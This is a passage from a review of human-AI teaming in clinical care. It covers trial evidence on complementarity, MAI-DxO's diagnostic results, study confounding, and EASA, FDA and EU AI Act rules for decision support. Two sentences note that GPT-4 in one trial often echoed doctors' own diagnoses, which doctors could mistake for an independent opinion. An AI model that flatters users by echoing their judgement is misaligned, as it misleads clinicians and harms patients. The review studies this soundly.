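Accuracy is also only one possible benefit. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people and AI together screened cancer patients for clinical trials. The teams were as accurate as people reading the charts by hand and took much less time, a gain that a review counting only correct answers would miss. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published from 2015 to 2025, found that most reported some benefit from combining people and AI.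 But researchers defined effectiveness in different ways and usually studied short tasks, so they seldom measured patients' outcomes.

### What short experiments may miss

The pooled experiments could underestimate what people and AI can achieve over a longer period. Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team and recorded what chance participants had to learn. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback.

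Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g = -0.31$, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, pairs did somewhat better than either alone, though the interval included zero ($g = 0.30$, −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This fits the evidence from single answers, where explanations persuaded people who couldn't check them. Someone who learns the outcome of each case can learn which explanations tend to come with wrong answers.

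But no experiment in the set varied feedback while holding the rest constant, and only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. The studies with feedback may have been more favourable in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other factors from the earlier meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still call for experiments that test feedback directly.

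This kind of learning is the best argument for joint practice, since a department that uses a system for years can find out where it fails, but time alone isn't enough. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps when it is accurate and prompt, and hinders learning when it is delayed or unreliable. Nurses on the sepsis ward often don't find out whether an alert was right, so they could learn less about the software in a year there than in an afternoon reviewing records that show whether each alert was right.

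### What happens as the AI pulls ahead

The person who scored 914 had fixed habits. They overruled the AI in 10% of the cases where only it was right, and kept their own answer in 40% of the cases where only they were right. If the AI improves while the person's accuracy and habits stay the same, complementarity disappears:

| AI's accuracy | Cases only the person gets right | Pair's score | Difference from the AI alone |
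|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 848 | +48 |
| 90% | 80 | 914 | +14 |
| 95% | 40 | 947 | −3 |
| 98% | 16 | 967 | −13 |

The person hasn't become lazier or more trusting. A better AI leaves fewer errors for them to correct and slightly more correct answers for them to overrule. If errors are independent, a person with accuracy $h$ can improve on an AI with accuracy $a$ only if

$$\frac{\text{share of their own right answers they keep}}{\text{share of the AI's right answers they overrule}} > \frac{a/(1-a)}{h/(1-h)}$$

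where each share refers to cases in which only one of the two is right. This person's ratio is $0.4/0.1 = 4$. The ratio needed is 2.25 when the AI is 90% accurate, 4.75 at 95% and 12.25 at 98%.

Some AI systems now have a lead much larger than any in the seven clinical studies. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, a post from October 2026, presents MAI-DxO, which works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time and generalist doctors 36.1%, although the doctors could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests the system chose would also have cost a third to a half as much as those the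 doctors chose.

These figures compare the AI alone with doctors alone, so we can't tell from them how doctors would do with the system's help. But they do indicate how hard it would be for a doctor to improve on the system's diagnoses. If errors were independent, only the doctor would be right in about 18 of the 304 difficult cases, and only the system in about 162. A doctor who correctly overruled the system in all 18 would still do worse than the system alone if they also overruled it in more than 18 of the 162. The doctor is probably the only one who is right in fewer than 18 cases, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

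The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or medical teams usually handle such cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Using simulated patients also removed some of what a doctor can contribute at the bedside.

MAI-DxO has several AI agents discuss a case as if they were a medical team, but most of its accuracy came from the language models it runs on. How much the discussion helped depended on how good the model already was. According to UA.News, GPT-5 with a short prompt and no discussion was right in 78.9% of the difficult cases, and the discussion added about four percentage points. It raised the score of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to nearly 69%. In the emergency cases, the discussion did not significantly improve accuracy.

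Some researchers object to using the AI alone as a benchmark. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that doctors with AI should be compared with doctors without it, because rules require human oversight and clinics use AI to support decisions. By that standard, the more stubborn user in the worked example is a success, making 896 correct decisions with the AI instead of 800 without it. The AI alone would make 900, but that isn't an option if the law requires a person to decide.

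This is a good reason to adopt a system that helps people, even if the AI would score higher alone. But a hospital that ignored the AI's score when working alone would not notice that its staff were overruling good advice, or that a different procedure might do better. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that helping people may be the right aim where full automation is ruled out on legal, ethical or safety grounds. They also think many experiments gave people and AI the wrong jobs, because usually both made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those three was positive ($g = 0.22$) but far too uncertain to show a benefit.

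A count of correct answers can also hide what the person contributes. Suppose the 32 AI errors that the stubborn user corrected were all missed cases of sepsis, and the 36 correct answers they overruled were all for patients without sepsis, whom they wrongly flagged. The pair makes four more mistakes than the AI alone but misses 32 fewer sepsis cases. The alert threshold on the invented ward is based on a missed case being nine times as bad as a false alarm, so by that standard the pair does much better than the AI. It would do much worse if the two kinds of mistake were reversed, so a hospital needs to know which errors its staff correct as well as how many.

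### Which studies count as evidence for teamwork

To compare levels of teaming, a reviewer first has to know which level each study examined. Shi and colleagues tested how far titles and abstracts can be trusted for this. They first judged from titles and abstracts that 74 of their 86 papers probably contained direct evidence about an arrangement of people and AI. After reading the full texts, they kept only 38 of those 74. Of the 36 they removed, 16 could inform a theory but didn't report a suitable arrangement, 12 were reviews or background theory, and eight described the arrangement too poorly to classify. Four of the 12 papers that had looked borderline turned out to contain direct evidence.

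Fourteen of the 27 one-person studies add to the problem by using team vocabulary for their outcomes or claims. Shi and colleagues give the example of the endoscopy experiment and the simulated intensive-care study. A review that pooled the two as evidence on "clinical teamwork" would use the endoscopy experiment to support a claim about colleagues, although the experiment involved none.

Who can see the AI's output also determines what a study can show. A study in which one doctor sees it privately can show how that doctor uses advice, while a study in which the whole team sees it may show how people coordinate. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who saw the output, so readers often can't tell which kind of evidence they have.

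Because Shi and colleagues chose their papers for variety, the share that dropped out isn't an estimate for the whole field. Their coding also involved a lot of judgement. Only 24 of the papers had more than one coder. One pair of coders agreed on the type of arrangement in 9 of 16 papers, and another pair in 7 of 15, before a lead researcher settled the final labels. Other researchers would probably get somewhat different counts. Trained readers with the full text often couldn't agree on who was working with whom, which is itself informative.

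Automated screening is unlikely to solve this soon. Shi and colleagues gave titles, abstracts and similar details to two language models, each under two conditions. All four runs agreed on the arrangement in 59 papers, but 20 of those answers differed from the final labels. The models were also worse at recognising teams of several people than pairs of one person and one AI. Reviewers who relied on them could unknowingly collect too little evidence about team coordination.

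### Why it is hard to isolate the level of teaming

Even with perfect labels, comparing studies from different levels would not show the effect of closer teaming. Consider two hypothetical studies whose participants have the same accuracy and habits as the person who scored 914. In one, people see a single answer from an AI that is 95% accurate, and they get 947 out of 1,000, just below the AI. In the other, people hold a dialogue with an AI that is 80% accurate, and they get 848, well above either alone. The results differ only because of the AI's accuracy, since people resolve disagreements the same way in both studies, but a reviewer might credit the dialogue with creating complementarity.

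In research on decision support, at least four other things tend to change with the level of teaming. When they do, nobody can tell whether the level or one of the other changes caused the result, a problem researchers call confounding.

| | Typical transaction study | Typical dialogue study | Typical team study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between fixed labels for an image | Write a diagnosis or plan for a written case | Treat a simulated patient |
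| Interface | A label, a mark or a score | A chat window | Shared screens and conversation |
| People | Specialists, students or the public | Mostly doctors | Doctors and nurses together |
| AI | A model built for one task, or a simulated one | A general language model | A device or an agent with a narrow role |

Dialogue studies might look better than transaction studies because of their tasks, even if the conversation contributed nothing. They often ask for open-ended answers, and a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did better on open-ended work than on choices between fixed options, relative to the better of the person or the AI working alone. The meta-analysis also doesn't allow a direct comparison of levels of teaming. In more than 95% of its systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so its averages mainly describe advice-taking.

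Better study planning can't remove all of this confounding. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) divides the design of decision-support systems into six elements and argues that each shapes the others: the social and technical setting, assumptions about how people decide, the people involved, the AI's capabilities, the interaction, and the way researchers evaluate the result. For example, a doctor resuscitating a patient has no time for a long exchange with a chatbot, so the setting partly determines which level of teaming is possible. Studies of dialogue will therefore tend to involve slower decisions and people who have time to think.

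An experiment could still come much closer to isolating the effect of the level of teaming. Researchers could use one model and one set of cases, randomly assign doctors either to see the model's answer or to discuss the case with it, and give both groups the same amount of time. A third group could spend that time reviewing the case again without AI. Every doctor would record a first answer, so the researchers could count how often each group using the AI corrected it and how often they wrongly overruled it.

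Detecting a small difference in decision accuracy would take a large study. If the true rates in two groups were 914 and 896 correct decisions per 1,000, researchers would need about 4,200 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every decision were independent. Seventy doctors who each work through six cases produce 420 decisions in total.

The dialogue group would present another difficulty because the AI's answer can change once a doctor starts talking to it. The GPT-4 software in the trial by Everett's team often repeated the doctor's diagnoses, so the same model may be less independent in a conversation than in a transaction. To measure how the AI performs alone, researchers would have to save and score the answer it gives before the doctor types anything.

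Testing team coordination also requires a comparison with a team that has no AI, since four people with an AI may outperform one person with an AI simply because there are four of them. Joint practice is harder to test because a short experiment can't reproduce two years of shared habits. A group of hospitals could run a two-year trial in which all wards use the same software and a randomly chosen set also receives monthly error reviews and feedback. During the trial, staff would leave, the mix of patients would shift and the developer would update the model. Randomisation could spread these changes evenly between the two sets of wards, provided there were enough wards and they all received the same updates. To separate the benefit of the software from that of regularly discussing mistakes, the trial would also need some wards that held the reviews without the software.

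## What do rules and design guidance require at each level?

Regulators have to write rules for these systems without trials showing which kind of teaming works best. Most of their rules depend on who makes and carries out a decision, and they cover how people and software reason together in much less detail.

### Aviation: from assistance to advanced automation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and aviation equipment. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) divides AI systems into three levels with two classes each. This division builds on the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated. At Level 1, the system helps a user who makes every decision. At Level 2, the system can also choose and carry out actions, while the user oversees and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and either a remote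 user steps in after an alert or there is no user.

| Class | What the system does | What the user needs explained | Shared awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Nothing beyond existing rules for displays | Not required |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Enough to judge a suggestion | Not required |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks fixed in advance, under the user's direction | What the system has decided and done, with reasons where useful | Not required |
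| 2B: collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions, and can exchange tasks with the user | Enough to negotiate over a plan | Required |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Runs by itself unless the user steps in after an alert | Enough to override the system | Left to later guidance |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Runs without a user | Nothing, since there is no user | Not applicable |

The need for explanations to the user therefore increases up to the collaboration level and disappears at the highest level, although engineers and accident investigators still need them. From class 1B upwards, developers should match the amount of detail to the task, the user's expertise and the time available. Users should be able to ask for more detail, and should get a warning when the system is operating in unsafe conditions. EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens during an emergency.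 Pilots then have to rely on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

An assistant that configures an aircraft for landing is cooperating, because it does a fixed set of tasks towards the pilot's goal and reports back. A virtual co-pilot would be collaborating. The pilot might let it handle the radio for the rest of the flight, and each would need up-to-date information about what the other was doing. EASA wants such a system to maintain a representation of the aircraft, its surroundings and the pilot's state. If the pilot's plan looks weak, the system should propose a better one with reasons, and respond if the pilot rejects it. It should also detect poor decisions made under time pressure, perhaps by recognizing stress in the pilot's voice.

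EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of these objectives. After a short workshop with 20 people working on digital assistants for aviation, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* that current automation is not advanced enough for effective teaming. The evidence also doesn't support the demand that software track the pilot's state, since the National Academies committee considered it an open question whether such tracking improves performance.

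The sepsis alert stays at Level 1 however the ward uses it. If it gives only a score of 12%, it is class 1A, and adding a suggestion to take a blood culture would make it 1B. A chatbot that discusses the diagnosis with a doctor is also 1B, because the doctor still decides and acts. But EASA's objectives for defending an alternative and responding to a rejection are written for class 2B. The guidance for an advisory chatbot would therefore give a developer little help with the exchange itself, where the doctor on the ward ran into trouble. EASA has good reason to demand more of systems that act, since they can do harm before anyone has interpreted their output, but a system's authority is a poor guide to how much interpretation its advice needs.

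EASA rates criticality separately from class, because even a class 1A system can be critical to safety. For now, EASA won't accept machine learning in the most critical functions at any level.

EASA addresses long-term use mainly by placing duties on organisations. They should use recorded data to look for problems in service, including inputs that have drifted from those the system was designed for. The ward needed similar records to discover that its alert often missed patients on beta-blockers. Organisations should also adapt training, and users' licences should take account of AI. The guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so the system can adjust only through an update.

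None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments open until August 12. The draft adds Level 3 and more AI techniques. EASA's (2026) paper for a September conference still describes both documents as proposals, and also lists a Level 0 for software that analyses information in the background without a direct user.

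### The US test: can the professional review the basis?

In the United States, the first question about medical software is whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

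- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices that measure the body.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them.

The law firm Hooper Lundy reproduces the law quoted here. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software meeting all four conditions is exempt from regulation as a device. The tools that mark polyps or possible breast cancers fail the first condition, however clear their explanations are.

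For a single answer, the review condition works fairly well. The law firm Frier Levitt says FDA recommends that the software or its label state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and explain in plain language how developers built and tested the algorithm. According to an article in the National Law Review, the professional should also see relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. On the ward, a list of inputs and test results would help more than a list of the model's weights. The list of inputs would show that the model doesn't use drug records, so a doctor could realise that it had missed the beta-blocker. The nurse could use test results from a similar ward to estimate how many alerts are right.

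FDA issued guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29, according to the transcript of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Hooper Lundy reports that under the January revision, FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. An alert that proposes one action therefore doesn't have to list alternatives just to avoid enforcement.

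Time pressure still counts against an exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA now considers it under the review condition, because a professional in a hurry may not be able to check a recommendation independently. FDA also considers how automated the software is, according to another National Law Review article. FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", but delay is dangerous in sepsis, so the ward's alert would probably remain a device even if it came with a complete explanation. EASA and FDA both recognise that people under pressure have little time for explanations. EASA's answer is to teach users about the system beforehand, while FDA treats the lack of time as a reason to regulate the software.

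The test depends on what the developer intends and what the software makes possible. Exempt software doesn't become a device just because a nurse accepts every alert without looking at the reasons. EASA's 2026 conference paper proposes a stricter test for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without verifying it. A regulator using that approach would have to know how people use the software as well as what it displays.

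#### Beyond a single answer

Dialogue is harder to fit into the US test, and Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address AI. In the doctor's conversation about the surgical patient, the estimate rose when the doctor mentioned the beta-blocker and fell again when the doctor just repeated an opinion. A general account of how developers built the model wouldn't show that only the first change had a good reason. The doctor would need a record of what changed each answer.

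The test also guards against professionals relying too much on software, but not against software basing its output on the professional's own judgment. In the trial by Everett's team, GPT-4 often repeated the doctor's own diagnoses. A doctor could review the reasons given for those diagnoses, find them sound, and still mistake them for an independent second opinion.

In a team, it may be unclear whose review counts. At Duke, the nurses could see the sepsis cards, but the doctors who made the decisions heard about them by phone. Software could give the nurse everything needed to review a recommendation while the person who acts on it gets a one-minute summary.

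Joint practice exposes a different gap, because some changes show up only across many patients. The ward's software update would have removed the surgical patient's alert, and staff can't review the basis of an alert that never appears. A new nurse who has always worked with the software might also see the full basis for its advice but lack the experience to judge it. The US test was designed to decide which software FDA regulates, so leaving these problems open isn't a failure of the law. But an exemption isn't evidence that a hospital's staff can review the software's advice.

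### Three classes of approved device

Devices that FDA does regulate vary in how much of the work they leave to the clinician. Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making* describes three classes that researchers at an Australian university proposed after analysing approved devices that use machine learning.

With an *assistive* device, the clinician and the software do overlapping work. For example, both look for cancers on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether to agree with the software's marks. A device that provides *autonomous information* does a separate part of the work, such as measuring a patient's heart rhythm, and the clinician relies on the result to make a diagnosis. A device that makes an *autonomous decision* completes the clinical task. For example, IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease, so a family doctor can refer a patient to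 a specialist without interpreting the photograph of the eye.

These classes show who can notice a mistake. A radiologist can compare a mark with the scan, but a family doctor who can't read eye photographs can't independently check IDx-DR's answer. That doctor mainly needs to know which patients the system suits and what to do with a positive result. The evidence behind the device's approval has to replace case-by-case review.

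The sepsis alert could fit more than one class. No nurse calculates the 12% by hand, so the score resembles autonomous information. But nurses also look at the patient and judge for themselves whether she might have sepsis, which makes the alert assistive. If they stopped making that judgement, the alert would be closer to an autonomous decision in practice, even though its approval hadn't changed.

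### What the EU asks overseers to understand

The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the person. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions or unexpected results
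- stay aware that they may come to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement would have mattered at Duke, where some nurses could see a high risk but felt unable to press a doctor about it.

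Article 14 explicitly requires that users be able to interpret a system's output correctly, so a provider can't satisfy it just by listing the inputs behind a score. The article is much less specific about teams. Its only rule involving several people covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for sepsis alerts about who checks what or who responds.

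Monitoring is also difficult for one overseer, because a single nurse handles too few alerts to reliably notice unexpected results. Overseers would need the ward's combined records.

The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The second is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which would normally include a sepsis alert sold as a medical device.

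### A flowchart for intensive care

These rules set conditions for using a system but don't specify how much of a task a hospital should give it. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, tried to answer that question for intensive care. They first identified six core tasks, partly from notes on 30 morning shifts. They then surveyed 19 data scientists from universities and industry, and interviewed 61 clinicians (25 doctors and 36 nurses) for 60 to 90 minutes each.

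The data scientists took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. They chose between four levels, which differ from both EASA's levels and the four levels of teaming:

1. AI can't significantly improve what people do.
2. AI helps, but people are always needed.
3. AI could do the task alone, but people make it more reliable.
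4. AI does the task alone, and people only deal with problems.

The survey ended after three rounds, when more than 70% agreed on a level for every task.

| Task | Level chosen | Agreement in the last round | Said AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 72.7% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90.1% | 92% |
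| Making a diagnosis | 2 | 90.1% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% | 0% |

The clinicians mostly had similar views, but they didn't vote on levels in the same way. They welcomed automatic monitoring only if it was reliable enough that they didn't have to keep watching it. One nurse called having to do so a "double effort". The groups differed most on diagnosis. Nearly half the data scientists opposed using AI for it, because of bias or because it might undermine doctors' professional identity. The clinicians all supported it as long as they kept the final decision. They worried more that standardised advice would overlook what was unusual about a patient.

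The percentages are hard to reconcile with 19 respondents. In the votes on levels, one expert is 9.1%, which implies 11 answers. In the question about whether to use AI, "all but one" is 92%, which implies 12 or 13. Bienefeld and colleagues report that nobody dropped out. They acknowledge that showing people the group's answers can create pressure to conform.

They used these views and earlier research to draw a flowchart for choosing a level. Under this flowchart, a hospital should choose level 4 if the AI is almost perfectly reliable and raises no ethical or social concerns. It should choose level 2 or 3 if the AI is less reliable, but users can interpret it or someone other than the users is accountable for the results. If the AI is neither reliable nor interpretable and users remain accountable, the hospital should choose level 1 or not use AI.

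#### Trying it on the sepsis alert

The ward's software catches 80% of sepsis cases, and 30% of its alerts are right, so the ward can't use it at level 4. The next step depends on what "interpretable" means. If the nurse sees only the 12% score, has no other information about the alerts and is accountable for the decision, the flowchart leads to level 1, and the ward shouldn't use the software. If the nurse only needs to know what the score refers to and how often alerts are right, the ward can choose level 2 or 3. The clinicians in the study leaned towards this broader meaning, since they didn't think they had to understand an algorithm to interpret its results.

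Outcomes also give some support to the broader meaning. In the experiment by Reverberi's team, endoscopists became more accurate when they saw an AI diagnosis that came without reasons. A ward that rejected every unexplained system could lose a similar benefit.

The accountability step is odder. Suppose the nurse can't interpret the score, but the hospital makes the software company legally accountable for the results. The flowchart then allows level 2 or 3, although the nurse is no better at telling real alerts from false ones. Making the company accountable would be fairer to the nurse and might give the company a reason to improve its software, but it wouldn't make the nurse's immediate decision safer.

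Reliability also needs a clearer definition. In a clinic where 1% of patients had sepsis, software that caught 99% of cases and correctly gave no alert for 99% of other patients would still be right in only half of its alerts. Bienefeld and colleagues also describe the level 4 standard both as near perfection and as performing at least as well as people, but these standards can be very different. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which far outscored doctors on difficult cases, would easily meet the second standard but not the first, because it was wrong about one case in six.

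The study didn't measure patient outcomes at any level, so the choice of level for each task rests on opinion, as does the assumption behind level 3 that people make a capable AI more reliable. In four of the seven clinical studies that Campagner's team analysed, doctors using AI did worse than the AI alone. The data scientists' choices also lead to three different levels for the sepsis alert, because the software monitors patients (level 4), analyses their data (level 3) and helps with a diagnosis (level 2). A hospital could compare two of these options by running the alert as advice to the nurse on some wards and as an automatic call to a doctor on others, then counting missed sepsis cases, unnecessary antibiotics and deaths.
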